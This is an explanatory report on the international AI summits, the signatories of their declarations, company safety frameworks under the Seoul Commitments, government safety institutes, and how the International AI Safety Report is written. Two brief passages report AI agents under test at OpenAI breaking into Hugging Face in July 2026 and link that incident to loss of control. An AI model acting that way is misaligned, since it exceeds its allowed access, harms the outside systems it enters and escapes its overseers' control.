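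Follow-up was never strong, and it weakened after Seoul. The Paris signatories listed a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit as occasions "to follow up on our commitments", but did not list India's summit, the next in the series. The New Delhi text does not name any next meeting.

### Did weaker text bring in more governments?

The number of countries endorsing a summit's broadest text went from 28 at Bletchley to 27 in Seoul, 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. Over the same period governments wrote less and less about severe risks. The increase in signatures doesn't by itself show that they gave up substance to get more countries to sign, because it partly reflects how many countries were invited. Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, so its declaration could not have had 90 signatories, and later hosts invited far more.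 The share of attending countries that signed also rose, from less than six in ten in Paris to about three in four of the roughly 118 that Millennium Post's *AI for All* counted in New Delhi.

According to the official lists, 51 countries endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts. Seven countries endorsed only the Paris text, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand. Another 39 endorsed only the New Delhi text, including India's neighbours Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. An invitation from Delhi may have mattered more to these governments than the wording did. China had signed the Paris text despite its human rights language.

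The case for a trade is clearest with the United States. American officials reportedly disliked four words in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration omits three of them, "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", and uses the fourth, "open", only in "open-source". It also drops the passages on the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, and adds a reference to "respecting national sovereignty". These changes would have made the declaration much easier for the Trump administration to endorse. Neither India nor the United States has published an account of the negotiations, though, so India may have left the words out for reasons of its own.

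The negotiators had settled the wording before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration, is almost identical to the final version. It reached EU delegations as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) and is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version must have existed.

Britain's decisions are harder to explain. It objected that the Paris text was not clear enough on global governance and had too little on national security, yet it endorsed the New Delhi text, which has less on both. Either the government had come to care less about those two points or they were never the whole reason. Britain took the same side as the United States in both years, which makes Downing Street's denial less convincing but does not disprove it.

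Weaker text probably helped to bring in the United States, and perhaps the United Kingdom. For most of the other newcomers, there is no sign that stronger wording would have kept them away.

### Three explanations for the wider agenda

The change of government in the United States probably did not cause the shift, because the French plans predated it. When Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, the French contact groups had been meeting for months, and French officials had told CSIS about their five topics soon after the Seoul summit in May. Vance's speech could not have altered the Paris statement either, because the EU's member states had received the text for adoption on 7 February, four days before he spoke (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). American diplomats may have pressed for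 changes earlier, but their government was still unwilling to sign the text.

American policy could still have affected New Delhi. By then negotiators knew that the United States was prepared to stay out, and India had an obvious interest in getting the country with the most important AI companies to endorse its declaration. This would help explain why so much was dropped between Paris and New Delhi, but not why India put access, skills and science at the centre.

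The host's interests explain much more, since each host can design a summit around what it wants. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety. France wanted investment and had nuclear electricity to offer. India wanted to present itself as an alternative to the United States and China, and Fortune credited its summit in a headline with a $200 billion boost. Each country chose themes that suited it, but almost any agenda can be made to look like something its host wanted. The early planning in France is better evidence, because the organisers chose the themes before outside events could have forced them to.

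Hosts were also responding to demand from governments whose countries have no frontier AI company. A summit about testing frontier models gives these governments little to do. They have more reason to ask about the price of computing power, or whether a model works in their languages. South Korea had begun to respond to them in 2024 by adding inclusivity to the agenda. Many developing countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which suggests that the wider agenda appealed to them, although endorsing the text required nothing of them.

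The weakness of this explanation is that France and India did much of the talking for these countries. The consultation in the French press kit was the organisers' own summary. Countries can also want affordable AI without wanting less work on safety, since an AI-enabled cyberattack or engineered disease would hurt even those that had no part in building the model. If demand from poorer countries had driven the negotiations, the declaration should have contained something they could use, such as a quantity of computing power or a fund to pay for it. India got 90 governments to agree that access mattered, but none of them promised in the declaration to provide it.

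## Have companies and governments kept their summit promises?

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025, but several of these frameworks lack things the companies had promised to include. Governments set up safety institutes, but in 2026 the United States temporarily stopped the best-funded one from seeing new American models early.

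### What the companies signed

Sixteen companies agreed to the Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine from the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai had joined them by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025). Three Chinese companies therefore made promises about severe risks, although China's government had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul.

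Each company promised that by the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The full text of the commitments, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses.

| Clause | What each company promised | What it could decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Whether to do this before and during training ("as appropriate") |
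| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether its models have crossed them | Where to put the thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | How much risk remains after safeguards |
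| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| VI | To follow clauses I to V and assign people and resources to the work | How to organise internal oversight |
| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments | Which details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to check its risks and its compliance | Whether to involve outsiders ("if at all") |

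Clause IV is the strictest, because it can require a company to give up a product. But the introduction to the Commitments allows companies to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they publish the changes and their reasons. No one is responsible for checking that companies comply.

### How many companies published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the 16 original signatories, already had detailed policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used those three policies as its examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

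METR also keeps a public list of signatories and their frameworks. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has 11 frameworks, including a draft by xAI. By December 2025, Nvidia's framework had brought the number to 12. Six signatories had published none: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Mistral missed the deadline although its home country, France, hosted the summit. METR also left out IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on devices.

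Other counts agree. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not kept their promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) put the number that had kept it at 12 in May 2025, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, still gave the same total in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that figure covers one year's activity and does not show how many signatories had kept their promise.

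The Midas Project applied a stricter test, checking each company's actions against every part of the promise. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, it reported that most of the original 16 had fallen short, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI, both on METR's list, had published something, but in the Midas Project's view not everything they had promised.

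### What the frameworks contain

Soon after the Seoul summit, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, warned that a company might publish a basically meaningless framework without people noticing. Researchers have since read the frameworks closely.

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared all 12 frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Different companies are missing from each group, and only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three elements in their frameworks. These six are fewer than a third of the 20 signatories. The figure is a rough guide to compliance with clauses II and IV, because the Commitments also let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating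 risk.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against a more demanding standard, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work or worked at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so closing much of the gap does not require new science.

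Some of the weakest areas matter for the Commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody had identified yet. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which makes the promise hard to break or check.

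These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul text, which sets a much lower standard than an aviation regulator would. They also cover only what companies wrote down, and a company can do more or less than its framework specifies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy specified no pre-release measures for identifying new kinds of risk, although the company ran testing programmes that could help find them.

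### Do companies follow their frameworks?

Outsiders often cannot tell whether companies have kept their promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* gives this as the main reason for hiring independent reviewers to check whether a company follows its framework. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 stood out for promising to commission such reviews. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies they assessed scored zero even on involving internal auditors.

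Having a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its systems under control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though OpenAI had one of the oldest frameworks.

### Anthropic's policy before and after Seoul

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. When Anthropic signed the Commitments in May 2024, its policy came close to clause IV.

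Five months later, Anthropic widened the exception. As Williams and Freund explain, it said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Clause IV makes no exception for competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

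*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic may have abandoned another early promise, about a future level of safeguards called ASL-4, when it released Claude 4 Opus. Anthropic's web page on the policy's history did not highlight the change, but linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it. Under the Commitments, companies are supposed to explain such changes to the public, and this one was easy to miss.

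The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, explains the change by arguing that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

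The first group includes keeping Anthropic's existing protections against people seeking help making chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which it must explain why it went ahead with a model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was glad to drop requirements that he felt were distorting Anthropic's safety work, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more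 positively, because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

Anthropic's latest policy still meets much of the Seoul text. It has capability thresholds (clause II), planned safeguards (clause III) and a named officer responsible for compliance (clause VI), and it improves on earlier versions in transparency (clause VII). It does not meet clause IV, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The policy no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

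Anthropic could reply that the Commitments allow approaches to evolve, and that it published the change with its reasons. That defence works, but it makes the Commitments much weaker. If a company may rewrite clause IV as long as it explains why, the strictest promise made in Seoul only requires companies to announce that they have dropped it. Anthropic also changed its promise before having to keep it. It says that the situation it fears, where it would pause alone while others continued, has not yet arisen.

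### The safety institutes and their network

Governments kept their promise to build public expertise better than most of their others. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The network that leaders had proposed in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as founding members. Kenya was a founding member although it had not signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had signed it but were represented only through the EU.

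Before that meeting, the British, American and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one of Meta's Llama models to see how differences in method affected the results. In 2025, members ran further joint tests on AI agents and on how models perform in different languages. These tests were the work on common methods that the governments had described in Seoul.

The two leading institutes then changed their names and priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the task of opposing foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome. The network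 dropped "safety" from its name at the end of 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The institutes cannot certify that a model is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues point out that the British one has said so itself. Testers cannot foresee every way a system could cause harm, and small changes in how they word a question can alter the result. They can still find dangerous abilities that a developer has missed, but only if they get access to the model in time.

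### Who gets to test a model before release?

In April 2024, almost six months after companies had discussed testing with Sunak at Bletchley Park, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, the government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

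Access later became routine enough that its absence made news. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without advance testing by the British institute, a first for an Anthropic model. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models. According to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

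The US government had already become much more protective of frontier models. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models over concerns about cyberattacks, then lifted most of the restrictions a few weeks later. President Trump also signed an order under which companies can voluntarily let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

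According to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. Asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

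The American request is hard to call a broken promise, because the Bletchley testing statement left outside testing mainly to the developer's home country. An American government that insists on going first is acting within those terms. But the statement was also meant to let governments test models together, and the request clearly set back that aim. British access still depends on the American government's goodwill as well as on the companies.

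### From voluntary promises to law

Legislators have since made parts of the Commitments compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The bill deals with the main weakness of the Seoul promise, because a company that ignores its published framework now breaks the law.

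The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework. The code is more precise than clause II because it requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

These laws also limit the effect of changes like Anthropic's. The company has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so weakening its voluntary policy does not release it from those duties. But California requires a company to follow whatever framework it has written, so this requirement places few demands on a company whose framework promises little.

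Companies have also continued to make voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally binding and has no connection with the summits. All six companies had already signed the Seoul Commitments and published frameworks, so the accord includes no promises from the companies that had not published one. The external auditor would be an advance on clause VIII of the Seoul Commitments, under which companies need only explain whether outsiders have any role.

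### What did the summits cause?

Safety frameworks predate the summits. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its policy about six weeks before the Bletchley summit. For that summit, the British government described similar practices in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which recommended setting risk thresholds in advance. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that the Seoul Commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

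The Seoul summit added a larger group of companies and a deadline. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) records that Magic published its policy in July 2024, before it signed. The other eight companies on METR's list published their first frameworks only after signing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. All 12 companies on the December 2025 list were signatories. Some might have published anyway, to imitate competitors or prepare for European rules, and companies that cared about safety were probably more willing to sign. The deadline also had little effect on the eight companies that signed and published nothing.

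The link between the Commitments and later laws is weaker. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, but legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy without any summit. The Commitments probably made such laws easier to pass, since companies could hardly argue that publishing a framework was impractical after promising to write one.

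The summits mattered more for other countries' safety institutes than for Britain's. Sunak had set up his taskforce before Bletchley, so Britain would probably have had a testing body anyway. The United States announced its own institute around the time of that summit. Without the summits, several countries might still have set up institutes, but there is less reason to think they would have started testing models together within a year.

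## How is the International AI Safety Report produced?

Independent researchers write the Report, and Bengio has the final say over its wording. The British government pays for at least part of the work and employs many of the people who organise it.

### The mandate and the interim report

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, the countries attending agreed to support the Report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio and a group of academics would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI, point out where more was needed, and publish the result before the next summit. The document lists 29 countries and the EU as represented, including the United States and China.

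The mandate set a "narrowly defined scope" limited to frontier models, but the May 2024 interim report by Bengio's team covered general-purpose AI, a wider category. The Logic, a Canadian news site, called the interim report "the world's highest-stakes literature review". In The Logic's summary, the report concluded that the field was moving very fast without a clear direction.

The team planned to finish the full version by the end of 2024, but it came out on 29 January 2025. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) offered the executive summary in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

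### Making the 2026 edition

Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before publication, and lasted until July. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, and Sören Mindermann of Mila advised Bengio in this phase. The main decision was the scope, which Bengio narrowed to emerging risks after what he describes as extensive consultation.

More than 30 people then wrote the text. Bengio and colleagues list two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. They used research published before December 2025. Some of it had not gone through peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before a journal accepts it. The Report's rules allow only high-quality sources of this kind, and allow them because the field moves quickly.

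The drafts went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then put together a single draft for the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and other industry bodies, and 30 civil society organisations. About 70 other people gave informal comments. The writers took up suggestions where they judged them appropriate.

While drafting the report, the team also issued two Key Updates, in October and November 2025. Its members explained in an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report" (*Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer, 2026). The full 220-page edition came out on 3 February 2026, 13 days before the New Delhi summit opened.

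### What "full discretion" means

According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, so no government, company or reviewer could make them add or remove a sentence. Within the writing team, the Chair decides what to include.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the most detailed rules, which give the Chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Officials wrote these rules for the first report and intended to review them before later ones, so some details may have changed by 2026. In July 2025, the government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page about the panel still described much the same process.

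Under the 2024 rules, if a panel member thinks a draft overstates, say, the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Bengio and the secretariat first look for wording the whole panel can accept. If they fail, Bengio decides. The member then sees a near-final version and can ask the team to record the disagreement in a footnote or an appendix, but cannot block the passage. Governments have much more power over the IPCC's summaries, which they approve line by line.

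The rules only require the panel to meet at least twice and give feedback. Its members' other job is to promote the findings in their own countries. Bengio overstated the panel's role when the UK government announced the first one. He said of the report that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing".

The writers may not, however, recommend policies. They can explain how well a safeguard works, but they cannot tell governments to require it. Each section lists key challenges for policymakers, which in places comes close to giving advice. The rule does not apply to ministers who write forewords. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data "essential".

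### Who sits on the Expert Advisory Panel

Most of the panel's seats go to countries invited to Bletchley Park, and the EU, the OECD and the UN have one each. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 shows that governments choose very different kinds of people. Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated researchers. France sent its national coordinator for AI, and Britain sent a departmental chief scientific adviser. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. The American member was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

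The seats for Australia and the Philippines were empty at the time. Australia later filled its seat with Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The panel therefore includes both scientists and officials. Having officials on it helps get the Report read inside governments, but would be a problem for the Report's independence if the panel controlled the text.

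### Who pays for the Report and organises it

The only figure the British government has published for the cost of the 2026 edition is £720,000, the value of a contract with Mila that was to run from June 2025 to March 2026 (UK government, *International Resource* award notice). In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in *International Resource* (2025) that it needed an outside organisation to recruit, employ and pay the specialists who would write the edition. It chose Mila in May without an open competition.

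The full cost is higher than that sum. Even if Mila had spent the whole sum on the 33 writers, they would have received an average of about £22,000 each. Many of them also have jobs at universities and research groups, so their employers probably bore some of the cost. The sum also excludes the reviewers' time and the British civil servants' salaries.

The secretariat had 14 named staff in 2026, nine at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila. Under the 2024 rules, it handles administration, helps recruit writers and sets up the panel with the countries concerned. It also collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on how to make the text useful to policymakers. Mila and DSIT share the press work, and the Office of the Chair's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* lists both as contacts.

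Britain has a larger role than any other government. It chose the Chair, hosts most of the secretariat and owns the copyright, although anyone may reuse the text under an open licence. British civil servants also coordinate the edits, so they have more contact with the drafts than other governments do. There is no public evidence that they have used this to change a finding, and Bengio could overrule them if they tried. Mila also has a role. Bengio founded the institute and is still its scientific adviser.

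### How the Report describes disagreement

Under the 2024 rules, the writers must state clearly where experts agree and explain where and why they disagree. The 2026 edition's summary of AI's effects on jobs is a good example.

The International AI Safety Report says that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". It does not take a side in economists' disagreement about how large the effects will be. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think that widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages.

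The report ends its discussion of jobs with the evidence so far. AI has had no visible effect on overall employment, but there are "some signs" of lower demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Readers can distinguish the prediction, the dispute and the evidence, and see that the evidence does not yet settle the dispute.

The summary is weaker at explaining why economists disagree. It does not say what the disagreement depends on, such as how quickly firms adopt AI or whether displaced workers can move into new jobs, and it does not indicate how many economists hold each view. A minister who reads only the summary would learn that the question is open but not what would help to answer it.

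### What changed between the two editions

The first edition covered a wide range of harms, including environmental damage, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, and chemical and biological attacks (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). The second edition is narrower in scope but contains more about the future.

| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
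|---|---|---|
| Focus | Risks of general-purpose AI in general | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Included | Dropped |
| Jobs | Included | Included |
| Scenarios from the OECD | None | Four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 |
| Forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute | None | Included |
| Countries on the panel | 30, including the United States | 29, without the United States |

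In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower focus. He argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that uncertainty is highest at the frontier. He also wanted the Report to complement other work, including that of the UN panel. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had proposed a similar division of labour about a year and a half earlier, with a broad UN report on AI and a separate annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI.

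The change also brought the Report closer to its mandate. Governments at Bletchley Park had asked for a narrow review of frontier AI, and the first edition was broader by choice. But the 2026 edition, published a year later, left out the evidence about bias and privacy that some readers had relied on. They would have to wait for the UN panel, which had not yet published anything when that edition came out.

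The writers interpreted "emerging risks" fairly loosely and kept the broad social questions of jobs and human autonomy in the report. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) highlights apps that create fake nude images, mostly of women. These apps do serious harm but do not need the most capable models. The writers also count some biology models as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt them to many tasks. One example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

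The scenarios and forecasts are meant to help policymakers plan when nobody knows how fast AI will improve. The OECD's four scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress than today. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, for example if AI systems start to accelerate AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions, contributed more specific forecasts of capabilities. The OECD also has a seat on the panel, so a reviewing organisation supplied some of the material.

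### Are the writers and reviewers balanced?

Companies and governments had influence over the content of the first edition, but no control. The British government went too far when it claimed in 2025 that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The same page praises the "valuable input" of industry leaders, and the writers included feedback where they thought it was needed.

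Nine of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the 2026 edition. Involving them makes sense because they know things about their models that outsiders do not and can correct mistakes, but they also have an interest in softening what the Report says about their products. The list of reviewers does not include xAI, Amazon or any Chinese company.

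The published lists do not fully separate industry from everyone else. Bengio and colleagues name the informal reviewers without giving their employers. These reviewers include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five of the 30 civil society reviewers, among them SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ people who wrote the Report.

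The 2024 rules require openness about sources and contributors' interests, but they do not require the team to publish what reviewers asked for or how it responded. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company persuaded the writers to drop or weaken a finding. Publishing the reviewers' comments would settle many doubts about such influence.

Nearly all of the 31 writers who list an institution work in Europe or North America. The clear exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Among the 24 senior advisers, two are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one is in Brazil and one is in Chile. Countries outside the richest regions are best represented on the panel, where Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia have seats, but the panel has the least power over the text. Some civil society reviewers, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies, add to the regional range,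 but they too can only comment.

This could affect what the Report covers. AI adoption is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may take different forms in different countries. Writers who live in places with little AI use, or where models work badly in the local language, would know more about those differences.

The range of opinion is better. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI will probably change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. Both camps can therefore object to a draft before it is final.

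Bengio has strong views of his own. Speaking to Transformer as a researcher rather than as Chair, he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, and compared this with the management of nuclear risks. He also said that people pay too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies or politicians hold on to power. The 2026 edition has no separate section on either problem, which suggests that the contents do not simply reflect his personal concerns. But because the Chair has the final say, the Report's balance still depends heavily on one person's judgement.

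### Why is the United States missing?

The United States was among the countries that gave the Report its mandate. When the 2025 edition launched, Electronic Specifier's *First International AI safety report* still named the country as a supporter, alongside China and France. Warren was on the panel list in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 countries, including China. The list is the same as before except that the United States is no longer on it.

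When the new edition was published, Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to back it. He said the government had given feedback on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so the reason is unknown.

The American government may have been withdrawing from international cooperation in general, as it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. But later in February it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so it was still willing to support some international texts on AI. The declaration names no severe risks, while the Report is largely about them. It is therefore plausible that the government objected to the Report's content, although no American official has confirmed this.

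The end of official American support had little practical effect on the text, because no government has to approve it. At least ten of the 33 writers work at American institutions, and the leading American developers reviewed the draft. The loss is mostly political. The country with the most important AI companies no longer officially supports the assessment of what their products can do, and no American nominee is left to promote the findings in Washington.

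### Will there be a 2027 edition?

By October 2026 there appeared to be no public announcement of a 2027 edition, its chair or its funding. In early 2025 the British government said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they found a suitable long-term international home for it, but the government does not seem to have named one. In the same announcement, it confirmed Bengio as Chair only for 2025, and he went on to finish the edition published in February 2026. The known contract with Mila was due to end on 31 March 2026.

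Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, Xinhua reported in July. The 2026 edition took about a year from initial planning to publication. On the same schedule, work on an edition for the Geneva summit in June 2027 would have had to start by about June 2026. The team may have started without announcing it, or may plan something shorter.

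## How well do the report's findings keep up with AI?

The 2026 edition's findings on what AI can do began to go out of date within months of its publication in February 2026, while its findings on jobs have lasted better. In July, an incident at OpenAI matched much of the report's chapter on loss of control, but it happened in the real world, where the report had found little sign of such behaviour.

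### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning a system can do very well on hard tasks and fail on easier ones. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

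Test results often overstate how useful an AI system is at work, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the evaluation gap. Some models were trained on the test questions, and most tests leave out the complications of a real job. One study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

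The evidence of misuse is strongest for crime. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has good figures on how often. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states also use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but the report reaches no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such abilities. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but its use for manipulation is not yet widespread.

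The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to judge how far practical obstacles would still stop a novice.

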